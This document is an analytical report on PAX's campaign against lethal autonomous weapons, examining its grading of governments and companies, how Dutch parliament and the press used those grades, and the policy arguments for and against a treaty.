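# PAX and the Killer Robots Debate: Influence, Criticism and Record

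## What is PAX, and how did it rate companies and states?

PAX is a Dutch peace organisation based in Utrecht that works to protect civilians from war and end armed violence. In 2013 it helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants a treaty against weapons that can choose and attack people on their own. By October 2019 the coalition had 129 member organisations in 60 countries, according to *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019). In its own surveys between 2017 and 2019, PAX compared the positions of European governments, described the military AI projects of seven states, and graded 50 technology firms and 50 arms producers. Journalists and politicians later quoted the grades.

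### Autonomous weapons, human control and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A person still decides to launch it but does not choose the particular target or the moment of attack. The example PAX's researchers discuss most is the loitering munition, a small expendable aircraft that circles over an area until a target appears and then flies into it. "Killer robot" is the campaign's name for an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control. Officials often say "fully autonomous weapon", though some use the term to mean a far more futuristic machine.

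Meaningful human control is the disputed standard for how much say a person must have over when, where and against what a weapon uses force. Most European governments accept the phrase but interpret it differently. In 2016, the Dutch government took the view that people can exercise enough control in the "wider loop" of an attack. As *Keeping Control* (Kayser and Denk, 2017) describes this position, it can be enough for humans to program the type of target and decide to deploy the weapon, even if nobody can stop the attack after launch. A weapon that meets this standard could still fail a stricter one that requires a human decision about each attack.

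States discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States use this UN treaty to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, and in 1995 they used it to ban blinding lasers. They put autonomous weapons on its agenda in 2013, held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, and have discussed the subject in a Group of Governmental Experts since 2017. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, non-governmental organisations may take part in the group alongside states, so campaigners such as PAX can join the discussions. Decisions require consensus, so a few unwilling governments can hold them up.

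Much of the argument there concerns international humanitarian law, or the laws of war, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Some governments doubt that a machine could ever make such judgements. Others think it is too early to tell, and a few expect machines to make them better than soldiers do.

### Comparing governments

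PAX began with European states in *Keeping Control*, published in October 2017. Kayser and Denk covered the members of the European Union and the European Free Trade Association, and the Holy See. They read government statements made at the CCW and elsewhere, working papers and national policies, and sent written questions to foreign ministries. Their cut-off was August 2017. Each state got a short profile. Some were very short, such as the one for Cyprus, which had not made its position clear.

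They found that governments were using the same words for different machines, and sorted the machines into groups. These ranged from existing defensive systems, which are fixed in place with a person nearby, to hypothetical systems that learn, rewrite their own rules and escape human control altogether. PAX was concerned about the weapons in between, which pick individual targets by criteria that someone programmed before deployment. All the European states agreed that there was a limit, but a government that set it at the hypothetical systems could condemn "lethal autonomous weapons" without condemning the middle group.

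The recommendations were modest for a campaigning organisation. Kayser and Denk asked states to agree on working definitions and to say explicitly what they would not accept. They also wanted answers to practical questions about human control, such as whether a person must control each attack or only the programming beforehand. Their formal recommendations did not include a treaty.

PAX updated the overview in November 2018 as *Crunch Time*, and again a year later as *Convergence?* (Kayser and Beck, 2019). The second update drew on narrower evidence, the statements that governments made at a single meeting of the expert group in March 2019. It concentrated on two agenda items: the human element in the use of force, and the options for dealing with the weapons. Twenty European states spoke at that meeting, at least 14 of them on the first item and 17 on the second.

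Kayser and Beck concluded that European views had moved closer together since 2017 and that there was now "clear agreement" on the need for human control. They reported that governments still disagreed about how to act on it. Austria wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and Switzerland saw a treaty as one option, while the United Kingdom, Poland and the Netherlands thought existing law was sufficient. Many governments liked a Franco-German proposal for a non-binding political declaration. This time PAX called for a legally binding instrument. It also suggested that willing states might work together if the consensus rule prevented the CCW from reaching an agreement.

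The claim of convergence is weaker than it looks, because agreement on the need for human control was not new in 2019. PAX had already written in 2017 that all European states saw that need. The reports also used different evidence. The 2017 report drew on several years of documents and ministries' answers, while the 2019 report drew on one week of speeches. PAX knew of no statements that week from Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia or Denmark, although the European Union gave a joint statement that covered its members.

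The agreement on human control was also thin, because its supporters differed on what it required. Czechia told the CCW in 2015 that the decision to end a life must remain under meaningful human control, but in the same year it warned against a pre-emptive ban. In March 2019 the British delegation described human control as the sum of many safeguards over a weapon's lifetime, including limits on its targets, range and task duration, and did not want to treat an operator in the loop as the sole guarantee. At the same meeting, Austria could not see how letting a machine select targets and decide to attack would be compatible with international law. Both governments count as supporters of human control. Kayser and Beck knew about these differences and asked states to specify which levels and forms of control they meant. They mentioned only in passing that more governments had begun to raise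 a treaty as an option, which was the more solid change between 2017 and 2019.

In May 2019, PAX's *The State of AI* outlined military AI projects in the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and South Korea. It warned that an AI arms race "is in its infancy", and asked states to ban lethal autonomous weapons and companies not to help develop them. In a passage that EWDN quoted in *AI arms race is starting, states and private companies should stop it*, the report said that people had control over the weapons at the time, but that keeping it would require clear rules in international law.

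### Grading companies

*The State of AI* was one of four reports in a PAX project called Reprogramming War, which examined those who might help to develop autonomous weapons. The other three covered technology firms, the arms industry, and universities and research institutes. PAX was open about the purpose, writing in its blog post *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector* of raising awareness among private companies and working towards policies for them. The grades rewarded companies for doing what PAX asked, above all adopting and publishing a policy.

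PAX published its first set of grades in August 2019 in *Don't be evil?*, which covered 50 firms in 12 countries, from giants such as Amazon to small makers of drones, ground robots and image-recognition software. *Slippery Slope* followed in November and covered 50 arms producers. Slijper, the PAX researcher who wrote it and was lead author of the earlier survey, chose its companies by starting with the 20 largest in two industry rankings. He then added lower-ranked firms active in unmanned systems and about a dozen small specialists from outside the top 100.

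PAX asked three questions about each company. Does it develop technology that could be relevant to lethal autonomous weapons? Does it work on relevant military projects or, for the arms producers, on increasingly autonomous weapons? Has it committed not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons? PAX used the answers to grade each company as follows.

| Grade | Technology firms (August 2019) | Arms producers (November 2019) |
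|---|---|---|
| Best practice | 7 firms: a clear commitment to keep their technology out of lethal autonomous weapons | 4 firms: a reply explaining how they ensure human control |
| Medium concern | 22 firms: those in between | 16 firms: relevant work and an explanation in reply, or no known relevant work and no reply |
| High concern | 21 firms: relevant technology, military projects and no commitment | 30 firms: relevant work and no meaningful reply |

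Google received the top grade although it clearly had relevant technology and had worked for the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association's *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* recounts that a staff protest in 2018 led Google not to seek renewal of a Pentagon contract. The third question decided its grade. Google's AI Principles of 2018, which it has since changed, ruled out AI for weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people. Google also told PAX that it had set up a formal review of new projects and had carried out more than 100 reviews. PAX's press release for the survey, *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*, quoted Google's own figure and held the company up as a good example.

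Microsoft also had relevant technology and military work but had not committed to staying out of lethal autonomous weapons, so PAX rated it high concern. PAX did not have to show that Microsoft was building such a weapon to give it this grade. In the press release, Slijper asked why Microsoft and Amazon were not denying that they were building them, and PAX wrote more bluntly in the headline that the two companies "won't say".

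PAX also named Clarifai, another American company, among firms that worked on relevant technology and "did not reply to numerous requests to clearly define their position". PAX rated a firm as high concern if it had relevant technology and military projects but had made no commitment, whether it had refused to make one or had never addressed the question.

### What a grade depended on

The arms survey can be checked more closely, because Slijper printed the questions and much of what companies wrote back. The two questions were whether the company was researching, developing or producing lethal autonomous weapons or key components of them, and whether it had a policy to prevent this and, if so, would share it. Eleven of the 50 companies responded and eight answered the questions. Two Israeli manufacturers, Elbit and IAI, wrote back to decline.

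Of those eight, Leonardo of Italy, Milrem of Estonia, QinetiQ of Britain and the French firm Arquus, a Volvo subsidiary, were rated best practice. The other four, BAE Systems, Northrop Grumman, ST Engineering and Thales, had a less clear position in Slijper's judgement, though he recorded that they too were not developing such weapons. The remaining 42 companies gave no answer, but only 30 companies were rated high concern, so at least 12 of the 16 medium-concern companies never answered the questions. The medium-concern grade does not distinguish them from firms that had given PAX an explicit denial.

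The grades partly reflect which companies answer letters from a Dutch peace organisation. No company could get the top grade without replying to PAX, whatever its chief executive had said in public. A failure to reply is sometimes informative, because a company with a good policy loses little by sending it. But PAX's message to the only public email address for CASC, a large Chinese state producer, bounced. Slijper disclosed this in an endnote but still listed CASC as a high-concern company for lacking a clear policy. European firms also replied far more often than American ones, of which only Northrop Grumman responded.

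Among the firms that did answer, grades depended heavily on wording. Under PAX's grading key, a company that explains how it ensures human control rates as best practice, but a company that does relevant work and gives the same explanation rates as medium concern. QinetiQ, which supplies a ground robot that can carry weapons, fits both descriptions. Slijper had to separate such firms by how clear he found their letters. QinetiQ's was very clear, since its policy forbids developing any system able to fire without human intervention. Leonardo's was less clear, since it endorsed having a human "in the loop", which normally means that a person must approve an attack, but also "on the loop", which normally means that a person supervises and can step in. Slijper still gave it best practice. BAE wrote of the need for "human input", and he remarked, fairly, that input suggests a more distant role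 than control. Yet a year earlier BAE had told Facing Finance, a German civil society group, that there should always be a human in the loop for the use of lethal force. BAE might well have received a better grade for the same products if it had sent PAX that sentence.

PAX gave a company's products little weight if the company had a good statement. Milrem makes THeMIS, a tracked vehicle on which several of the world's largest arms producers have mounted and tested weapons. Milrem assured PAX that the vehicle used autonomy only to move between waypoints and avoid obstacles, and that the company chose partners who shared its values. PAX could not inspect software or contracts to confirm either claim. Its first question also defined lethal autonomous weapons as those "without meaningful human control". PAX left companies to interpret that phrase, so a firm with a loose idea of control could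 honestly deny building such weapons.

PAX disclosed most of these limits. Slijper wrote that he relied on company websites, trusted media and the survey replies, that the overview was not exhaustive, and that he drew no conclusions from the apparent levels of autonomy in the products he described. He also acknowledged that a best-practice company might still make weapons with some autonomy. The grades are therefore a usable record of which companies had told PAX in 2019 where they stood, but poor evidence of what each company was building. The share of companies rated high concern, 30 out of 50, also can't be applied to the whole arms industry, because PAX picked many of the 50 for their work on unmanned weapons.

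PAX's publicity was less careful. In announcing *Slippery Slope*, PAX stated flatly that killer robots "are being developed" despite some companies' assurances, a claim about the weapons themselves that the survey could not establish. Slijper had noticed that many arms producers, after years of advertising autonomy, began adding "human in the loop" or "human control" to their product descriptions as the public debate grew. Grading companies on what they write gives them another reason to add such phrases, whether or not they change the weapon.

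## Who used the surveys, and did companies change?

PAX released *Don't be evil?* in August 2019, the week government experts met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. Newspapers far outside the Netherlands soon covered the survey. Two years later, a Dutch member of parliament used it, along with *Slippery Slope*, in a policy paper that asked her government to work for a treaty.

### What reporters made of the grades

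Newspapers around the world reprinted a story by Agence France-Presse, the French news agency. The South China Morning Post ran it as *US tech giants ‘putting world at risk of killer AI’, study finds*. That version opens by naming Amazon, Microsoft and Intel among companies "putting the world at risk through killer robot development". PAX had written in its own headline that tech companies "may be" putting the world at risk, but the newspaper's headline put the claim in quotation marks and dropped the "may be".

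The agency's last four words were the bigger mistake, because a high-concern grade did not mean that a company was developing a killer robot. The agency listed PAX's three criteria correctly in its next paragraph, then quoted Slijper's question about why Microsoft and Amazon were not denying it. PAX deserves some of the blame for the misreading, because the question suggests that there is something to deny.

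The agency also led with household names, though PAX had more concrete evidence about other companies. In the *Clingendael Spectator*, a Dutch magazine on international affairs, PAX described the Canadian firm AerialX's DroneBullet, a small kamikaze drone that can identify, track and attack other drones by itself. AerialX was working on a version that carried a warhead and could loiter over an area. PAX's case against Amazon was much less direct. It rested on the company's recognition software, drones and cloud infrastructure, and on its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

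Michael Klare's article for the Arms Control Association was more sober, but he confused PAX's grades. He described the high-concern companies as those that did military work and refused to answer the survey, yet he also put some companies that fit this description in the medium group. PAX separated the two groups by whether a company had made a commitment. Klare did make clear that some of the 22 companies in the medium group had never replied, a detail that was lost when the survey reached the Dutch parliament.

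### The Belhaj paper

Salima Belhaj was a member of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, for the liberal party D66. Belhaj (2021) argued in *Initiatiefnota van het lid Belhaj over Autonome Wapensystemen* that the government had accepted the principle of meaningful human control without working out what it required. She wanted a treaty to ban weapons that people cannot control in this way and to regulate the rest.

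Belhaj cited PAX's company surveys in two of her 60 footnotes. She cited *Slippery Slope* for her claim that military technology has sped up while politicians have failed to act on their words. She used *Don't be evil?* at more length, in a passage on the technology industry, to show how serious the threat was. The passage opened with a 2019 headline from the Dutch newspaper NRC, in translation "Tech companies invest in lethal, autonomous weapons". She then gave the survey's results and concluded that cooperation between defence ministries and technology companies was driving the development of new weapons.

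Her summary contains two errors. She described the 50 companies as large, although PAX had included small makers of drones and robots. She also wrote that the 22 companies in the middle had said they were not actively taking part in developing fully autonomous weapons. Some had, but others had told PAX nothing. The second error makes the industry look better than it did in PAX's findings, whereas the French agency's error had made it look worse. Neither affects Belhaj's main point that only seven of the 50 had expressly ruled out such work. The NRC headline is harder to reconcile with the rest of her paper, because she also wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet.

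Belhaj used PAX for background but based her proposals on other sources. Her case for a treaty drew on the laws of war, the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross and a 2015 report by two Dutch advisory councils, the AIV on international affairs and the CAVV on international law. Only one of her six requests concerned industry, and she cited nothing to support it. None of the six depended on a company's grade. She did not ask, for example, that high-concern companies be kept out of Dutch contracts. She also warned that rules for Dutch companies alone would lead to lost orders and jobs while competitors abroad gained. That warning supports a treaty, but it is in tension with PAX's request that each company set its own limits without waiting for the others.

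The surveys probably did not prompt her to write the paper either. Belhaj told a committee in December 2021 that she had noticed the gap in policy about two and a half years earlier. In another debate in October 2022, she said work had begun two years before the paper came out. Both remarks point to around June 2019, before PAX had graded any companies.

The defence and foreign ministers replied in June 2021 (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2021). They did not mention PAX or its grades, and on most points they said existing policy was enough.

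| What Belhaj asked for | What the ministers answered |
|---|---|
| A treaty banning fully autonomous weapons and guaranteeing human control over others | No commitment; they would review their position after new advice from the AIV and CAVV |
| Pressure on other countries to put legal reviews of new weapons into national law | The Netherlands already urged countries to set up such reviews |
| A list of the steps in targeting that a person must carry out | The 2016 "wider loop" policy already answered this |
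| No Dutch, EU or NATO support for developing fully autonomous weapons | For the EU's defence fund, a reference to international law was enough |
| A data recorder in every autonomous weapon the Netherlands buys or develops | All Dutch systems already recorded data, though what they recorded varied |
| Attention to partly autonomous weapons when parliament considers a military mission | All weapons available for a mission had already passed a legal review |

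The new advice arrived in early December 2021, days before the committee was due to debate the paper. The new defence minister, Henk Kamp, had asked for a postponement so that he could first consider the advice and the outcome of that month's CCW review conference (Kamp, 2021, *Brief van de minister van Defensie*). The committee held the debate anyway on 13 December, the day the conference opened.

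Nobody mentioned PAX in the debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2021). Kamp praised Belhaj's work but said that a treaty was not achievable at that point. Governments had talked for eight years without agreeing on definitions, and any treaty at the CCW would need consensus. Belhaj's party colleague Lisa van Ginneken nevertheless introduced a motion asking the government to argue for a ban at the conference. She based it on the conclusion of the advisory councils and Belhaj that fully autonomous weapons lack meaningful human control. Kamp advised against the motion.

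Van Ginneken had wanted a vote the next day, while the conference was still in session. She then asked to postpone the treaty motion and two others, so parliament did not vote on a treaty that week. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Initiatiefnota-Belhaj over autonome wapensystemen* records votes on only two motions, both from members wary of moving quickly. The house rejected one that would have stopped the cabinet from taking new positions until parliament had debated the cabinet's response to the advice. It adopted the other, which asked the government to work closely with NATO allies on the law and on military research.

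The cabinet later moved towards Belhaj's position. In the October 2022 debate, she said that it had taken up many of her points after the advisory councils reported (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2022). That order of events suggests that the councils influenced the cabinet more than her paper did, and the company surveys were only a small part of that paper.

In that debate, Jasper van Dijk, a Socialist member, read out part of an opinion piece that Daan Kayser and Jip van Dort had published in *de Volkskrant* that morning. Kayser had co-written PAX's surveys of governments. Van Dort worked for PAX and had previously been a policy adviser to Van Dijk's party. Van Dijk endorsed their call to set limits quickly, repeated their warning that a single country could block a treaty at the CCW, and asked the ministers to respond. He presented PAX's argument as a reason for ministers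 to act, which Belhaj had not done with the grades.

### Governments, scholars and banks

The use of the surveys of European governments is harder to trace than the use of the company grades. A diplomat who used *Keeping Control* to prepare for a meeting would have had no reason to cite it, so citations probably understate this kind of use. Citations are also a poor guide to influence, since an official report can mention campaigners without taking its policy from them.

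Cottier (2023), for example, wrote in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* that 54 non-governmental organisations had launched a campaign against killer robots. He was writing for the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. His number was well out of date, because Slijper had already put the coalition at 129 organisations in 2019. Cottier mentioned the campaign to show that people were worried. In his main recommendation, he backed a proposal made in Geneva by a group of European states to treat weapons outside all human control as unlawful and regulate the others.

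Scholars have studied some of the same questions as PAX. In *Contested views*, Badell and Schmitt (2022) used documents and seven interviews with diplomats and officials to trace the positions of European governments. They found that the governments agreed on the need for human control but disagreed over whether binding or non-binding rules should protect it. Kayser and Beck had reported much the same for PAX from the speeches of March 2019, so PAX seems to have described the governments' positions correctly.

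Badell and Schmitt's interviews also helped to explain why EU members had no common foreign-policy position on autonomous weapons, which is hard to learn from public statements. Some governments resisted a common position because they feared it would get in the way of building a worldwide coalition for a ban. Others did not want the EU involved in a matter of national security. Governments that resisted a common position could therefore want opposite things from a treaty.

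In written answers to the committee in 2021, Belhaj reported that the Dutch bank ABN AMRO and other international banks did not want to invest in fully autonomous weapons (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2021). She cited ABN AMRO's exclusion list and did not connect it with PAX. At the December debate, the Christian Democrat Derk Boswijk complained that banks and pension funds were investing less and less often in the defence industry because they feared for their reputations. Publicly naming companies could add to that fear, but Boswijk was talking about the arms industry as a whole and did not blame PAX or any other campaigner.

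When the committee asked Belhaj how much support her proposals had, the examples she gave from outside government were the Red Cross and a 2017 open letter in which 116 founders and heads of technology companies warned the UN about autonomous weapons. She did not cite the company surveys. The letter suited her purpose better because it showed what people in the industry wanted, while most of the companies PAX surveyed had made no commitment.

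### Google's pledge and the other companies

Google is the best-documented case of a company changing its policy, and it did so before PAX published any grades. In April 2018, thousands of employees began the protest by signing a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret video images. In the *Clingendael Spectator*, PAX described the letter first, then the end of the contract and the weapons pledge in Google's AI Principles, and claimed no credit for either change.

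PAX made Google's pledge sound broader than it was. It wrote that Google would not develop AI for weapons systems, but left out that the pledge covered only weapons meant to injure people. A system for shooting down missiles, for instance, might have been allowed under Google's wording but not under PAX's.

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge, along with the rest of its list of AI applications it would not pursue. The pledge had lasted less than seven years and had been the basis for Google's top grade, so descriptions of Google as an example of best practice apply only to the company as it was in 2019.

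Microsoft employees also protested, with less success. In October 2018 some of them published a letter urging the company not to bid for the Pentagon's cloud contract. In early 2019 others objected to a $480 million army contract for 100,000 augmented-reality headsets meant to help soldiers detect and engage an enemy first. When PAX published its survey in August 2019, Microsoft was still bidding for the cloud contract and had made no commitment on autonomous weapons. Staff pressure alone was evidently not enough, even at a company with technology and customers similar to Google's. Google may have had more to lose, or its managers may have been more willing to give way.

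The survey revealed some existing policies, including Google's internal reviews. VisionLabs, a Russian company that makes pattern-recognition software, told PAX that its contracts prohibited military use and that it monitored what its partners built. PAX recommended that the rest of the industry take similar steps by setting up an ethics committee to assess each new project and adding a contract clause against use in lethal autonomous weapons. Only the clause would bind anyone outside the company, and neither step would stop a company from changing its own policy, as Google later did.

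Companies had also been able to commit themselves without prompting from PAX. By the time of the survey, more than 240 companies and organisations had signed a 2018 pledge, published by the American Future of Life Institute, never to develop, produce or use lethal autonomous weapons. Arms producers had also begun writing "human control" into their product descriptions before Slijper surveyed them. PAX's grades came too late to have caused that change, though the wider public debate, which included PAX, may have encouraged it.

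No source shows that the survey's grades led any company to adopt a policy. Good evidence that the survey had an effect would be a company that had no policy in August 2019, adopted one afterwards and gave PAX's questions or grade as a reason. Neither PAX nor Klare named such a company, but both were writing soon after the survey came out, when few companies would have had time to respond.

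## What do opponents of a ban say, and how does PAX answer?

Few opponents of a ban mention PAX. Most of their objections would apply to any treaty on autonomous weapons, and a few concern the language of the wider campaign. None of the critics discussed here addressed PAX's company grades, even though the grades are weak evidence. The best-documented exchange with PAX took place in the Netherlands in the spring of 2016, when members of parliament put one of PAX's objections to ministers and got a written answer.

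### The wider loop

The argument began with the 2015 report by the AIV and CAVV, in which the two councils used "the wider loop" to mean NATO's six-phase targeting process. In the first five phases, people settle the rules of engagement, the targets, the choice of weapon and the likely harm to civilians. The weapon then attacks, and in the sixth phase people assess the result. The cabinet adopted the report's idea of the wider loop in March 2016.

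PAX replied in April with a policy brief, *Killer robots*, complaining that the cabinet had stretched "meaningful human control" until it meant nothing. An attack that was lawful at launch may be unlawful by the time the weapon strikes, for example if an enemy tank has driven into a populated area, fleeing civilians have come near it, or the troops have surrendered. PAX also asked how wide the preset limits could be, such as whether a weapon could hunt for targets in one street or a whole country, and for an hour or a month. It concluded that a person must have control when a weapon selects and attacks a target.

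Members of D66 put the objection to ministers and named PAX as its source. The ministers replied in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016) that a commander must judge before launch whether there are enough safeguards to keep the risk to civilians to a minimum, even if circumstances change quickly. If the commander thinks they might change too much, he or she does not launch the weapon. The ministers added that, with the technology of the time, such a weapon could lawfully be used in very few situations.

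That is a reasonable answer about changes a commander can foresee, but it does not address unforeseen changes, which were PAX's main worry. When D66 asked whether people should always be able to intervene after launch, the ministers said no. Their reassurance that use would be rare also depended on the state of the technology, so it would weaken as the technology improved.

PAX's objection is limited, though, because civilians can also walk into the path of an artillery shell, which nobody can call back. A loitering weapon is worse because it spends longer in the air and covers a larger area, so PAX's questions about streets and hours were the best part of its brief. The ministers wrote that they could not give an exact boundary because every situation was different.

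They also pointed out that some weapons could already select and attack targets by themselves. The Dutch forces had the Patriot air-defence missile and the Goalkeeper, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships, and both could operate very autonomously. But the ministers noted that operators supervise both systems. In the same answers, they wrote that the Netherlands owned no autonomous weapon as the councils defined it, one that nobody can stop after launch. By their own account, then, Patriot and Goalkeeper were poor precedents for such a weapon. PAX's *Stop Killer Robots* (2015) had already set defensive systems of this kind apart a year earlier.

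The cabinet's other main argument was that a moratorium was not technically or politically feasible. It was right about the politics, since most of the CCW's 121 members wanted only to keep talking and the ministers could list just twelve states that favoured new restrictions. But PAX had also asked for a national moratorium, which the Netherlands could have declared alone. The country would have given up little at the time, because the ministers said they had no plans to acquire such weapons. PAX suspected that the government wanted to keep its options open.

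The cabinet had also cited the International Committee of the Red Cross, which was not calling for a ban or a moratorium in 2015. The cabinet suggested that feasibility was one of the committee's reasons, but the Dutch Red Cross wrote to point out that the committee had said nothing about feasibility, and the ministers passed the correction on to parliament. In May 2021 the committee backed binding rules, as Belhaj noted in her paper, so opponents of a treaty can no longer cite it for support.

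### Is existing law enough?

The most common objection to a ban is that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Foreign minister Stef Blok made this argument in September 2019, after parliament asked the government to press for a treaty on new weapons that could cause mass destruction. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2019), he wrote that existing law was sufficient for now, that the new technologies were too diverse for one treaty, and that extra rules could hold back useful civilian work.

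Blok gave a fuller version two months later, in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2019). He defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that carries out the whole targeting process itself, from setting the military objective to choosing the time and place of attack. Such a weapon, he argued, was already unlawful because nobody could meaningfully control it, so a ban would add nothing. He thought a treaty on all other autonomous weapons would have to be too general to be of much use, and might do harm by implying that existing law was inadequate or prompting governments to reinterpret it.

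The first half of this argument is true almost by definition, because armies have little use for a weapon that chooses its own war aims. Blok put "killer robots" in this category, so his argument did not cover the preprogrammed weapons that worried PAX.

PAX had answered the general argument that existing law is enough in 2015. It observed that people say this in almost every arms-control negotiation, and that states had nevertheless added treaties on chemical and biological weapons, landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. PAX also said that the claim that the laws of war require human control is an assumption. Blok's own letter supports PAX on this point, because he was disappointed that governments had still not reached a consensus on meaningful human control. If governments cannot agree that the law requires such control, then not all of them consider a weapon without it clearly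 illegal.

Ministers had a better reply to the precedents, having told parliament in 2016 that states banned mines and chemical weapons because of their effects, such as unnecessary suffering or indiscriminate harm, not because people lacked control over them. Autonomy is a way of operating many different weapons, and its effects depend on the weapon and the setting. The treaty on blinding lasers is PAX's best precedent because states agreed on it before armies used the weapon widely, but even that treaty was meant to prevent a specific injury, blindness.

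The cabinet relied heavily on national weapon reviews. Under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state must check whether a new weapon would be lawful before acquiring it. PAX objected that few states carry out these reviews, that fewer publish them, and that landmines and cluster munitions had passed them. The ministers confirmed that these weapons had passed, explaining that they were legal at the time and that a review tests whether a weapon can be used lawfully, not whether armies will use it that way. They also admitted that they did not know which of the 174 states bound by the rule followed it. Reviews may well stop a weapon that can never distinguish soldiers from civilians, but they offer much less protection against one that can do so on a test range and fails in a city.

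PAX and the cabinet also disagreed about blame. PAX asked whether the manufacturer, the programmer or the commander would answer for an unlawful killing. The ministers saw no gap in responsibility because, they said, the commander who decides to use the weapon remains responsible. D66 then asked about war crimes caused by a malfunction or a programming error. The ministers answered that thorough testing would keep the weapon under control, which could help prevent such errors but doesn't settle who would be guilty if one led to a war crime.

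The United States and the United Kingdom still hold that existing law is adequate. *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), an analysis by the Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako for the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, reports that both have declined to support negotiations on a binding instrument. The British government says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, but it defines them as weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase that leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Russia was sceptical of the whole process early on, and in 2016 only Russia and China openly expressed reservations about setting up the expert group.

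The Dutch position has changed since Blok's answers. In June 2022 the cabinet fully accepted its advisers' recommendation to seek an international ban on fully autonomous weapons, as a member of parliament later noted in a written question recorded by the Tweede Kamer. The Eerste Kamer, the Dutch upper house, records that the advisers, the AIV and CAVV, also wanted governments to invest in partly autonomous weapons as well as regulate them, which was less welcome to PAX. Mako still counts the Netherlands among the more reserved European states, which prefer to rely on operational context and existing law.

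### Would autonomous weapons spare civilians?

Ministers also argued that a ban could lead to more deaths. *Vragen van het lid Belhaj (D66) aan de Minister van Defensie* (Belhaj and Bijleveld-Schouten, 2018) is an exchange about a call by the European Parliament for a ban. In it, Bijleveld-Schouten, then defence minister, wrote that autonomous weapons under meaningful human control can often react faster and more precisely than people, which can reduce the danger to civilians and soldiers. Blok made a similar case a year later to Koopmans, a member of the governing VVD party, in *Vragen van het lid Koopmans (VVD) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Koopmans and Blok, 2019). He listed better intelligence gathering, data analysis, speed and precision among the benefits.

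Neither minister gave figures, and most of the benefits on Blok's list do not require a machine to choose whom to attack. An army can use software to analyse images or steer a missile accurately while a person picks the target, and PAX does not object to that. The argument is strongest for defence against incoming missiles, where a human decision may come too late, but the ministers did not show that it also applies to attacks on people.

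PAX's 2015 paper addressed a related claim, that robots would commit fewer atrocities because they feel no hatred or desire for revenge. PAX replied that robots feel no compassion either, and that a good soldier has to weigh all of these emotions. The reply is appealing, but it doesn't show whether robots or soldiers would kill fewer civilians, and PAX had no more data than the ministers did.

PAX wrote that a machine should not make the decision to kill even if it could obey the laws of war, because this would violate the dignity of the victim, the soldier and the society that sent the soldier. PAX therefore did not treat the number of deaths as decisive, and anyone who accepts its argument can support a ban without waiting for evidence about casualties. Those who support a ban mainly to reduce deaths should be willing to change their minds if the machines turn out to kill fewer people.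 But PAX was not consistent. In the same paper it suggested that a considerable, plausible benefit for civilians might be a reason against a ban, which would make casualty figures relevant to its own position.

Bijleveld-Schouten counted the safety of soldiers as an advantage of these weapons, while PAX feared that governments would go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers were killed. When Socialist members asked about this in 2016, the ministers did not say whether they expected more wars. They replied that armies have always developed new weapons and that what mattered was whether the law allowed them.

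### Who would obey a ban?

Another objection to any treaty is that some governments would cheat while honest ones complied. Dutch ministers approached this through export controls and did not discuss inspections. GroenLinks, the green party, pointed out in 2016 that states had banned chemical weapons even though they also rely on civilian technology. The ministers answered that chemical weapons involve fairly simple equipment and materials from a limited number of industries. Much of an autonomous weapon is software, which is far harder to control and which carmakers, hospitals and banks also use. Two years later, Bijleveld-Schouten raised the same difficulty when she asked what exactly a ban would prohibit.

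The fear that a ban would harm civilian industry seems exaggerated. PAX wanted to ban weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, whatever technology they contain, and a self-driving car does not select or attack targets. Compliance would be hard to check, however, because a software change could allow a drone that once needed an operator's approval to act alone.

PAX did not explain in its 2015 or 2016 paper how anyone would detect this. It argued that the weapons would spread to dictators and terrorists if states did nothing, and accused the cabinet of relying on other countries' good intentions. That is a good reason to want a treaty, but it is not evidence that the treaty would restrain the people PAX was most worried about. The cabinet's preferred safeguard has the same problem, because each government reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the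 result.

Blok also wanted the United States, China and Russia on board, so in 2019 he regarded the CCW as the only suitable forum. A treaty without them would leave out some of the armies most able to build these weapons, but waiting for all three to agree lets any one of them block a treaty.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu, a small loitering munition made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, shows how much depends on definitions. In November 2019, Slijper, writing for PAX, cited it as an example of a weapon at risk of becoming autonomous. STM was adding facial recognition, expected the drone to serve near the Syrian border, and advertised that it could fly in swarms of 30. The company also said that the Kargu could attack autonomously once someone had entered the coordinates of a target. But the person who enters the coordinates has arguably chosen the target.

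In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts wrote that, during fighting in Libya, combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. Belhaj quoted the panel's sentence in a footnote.

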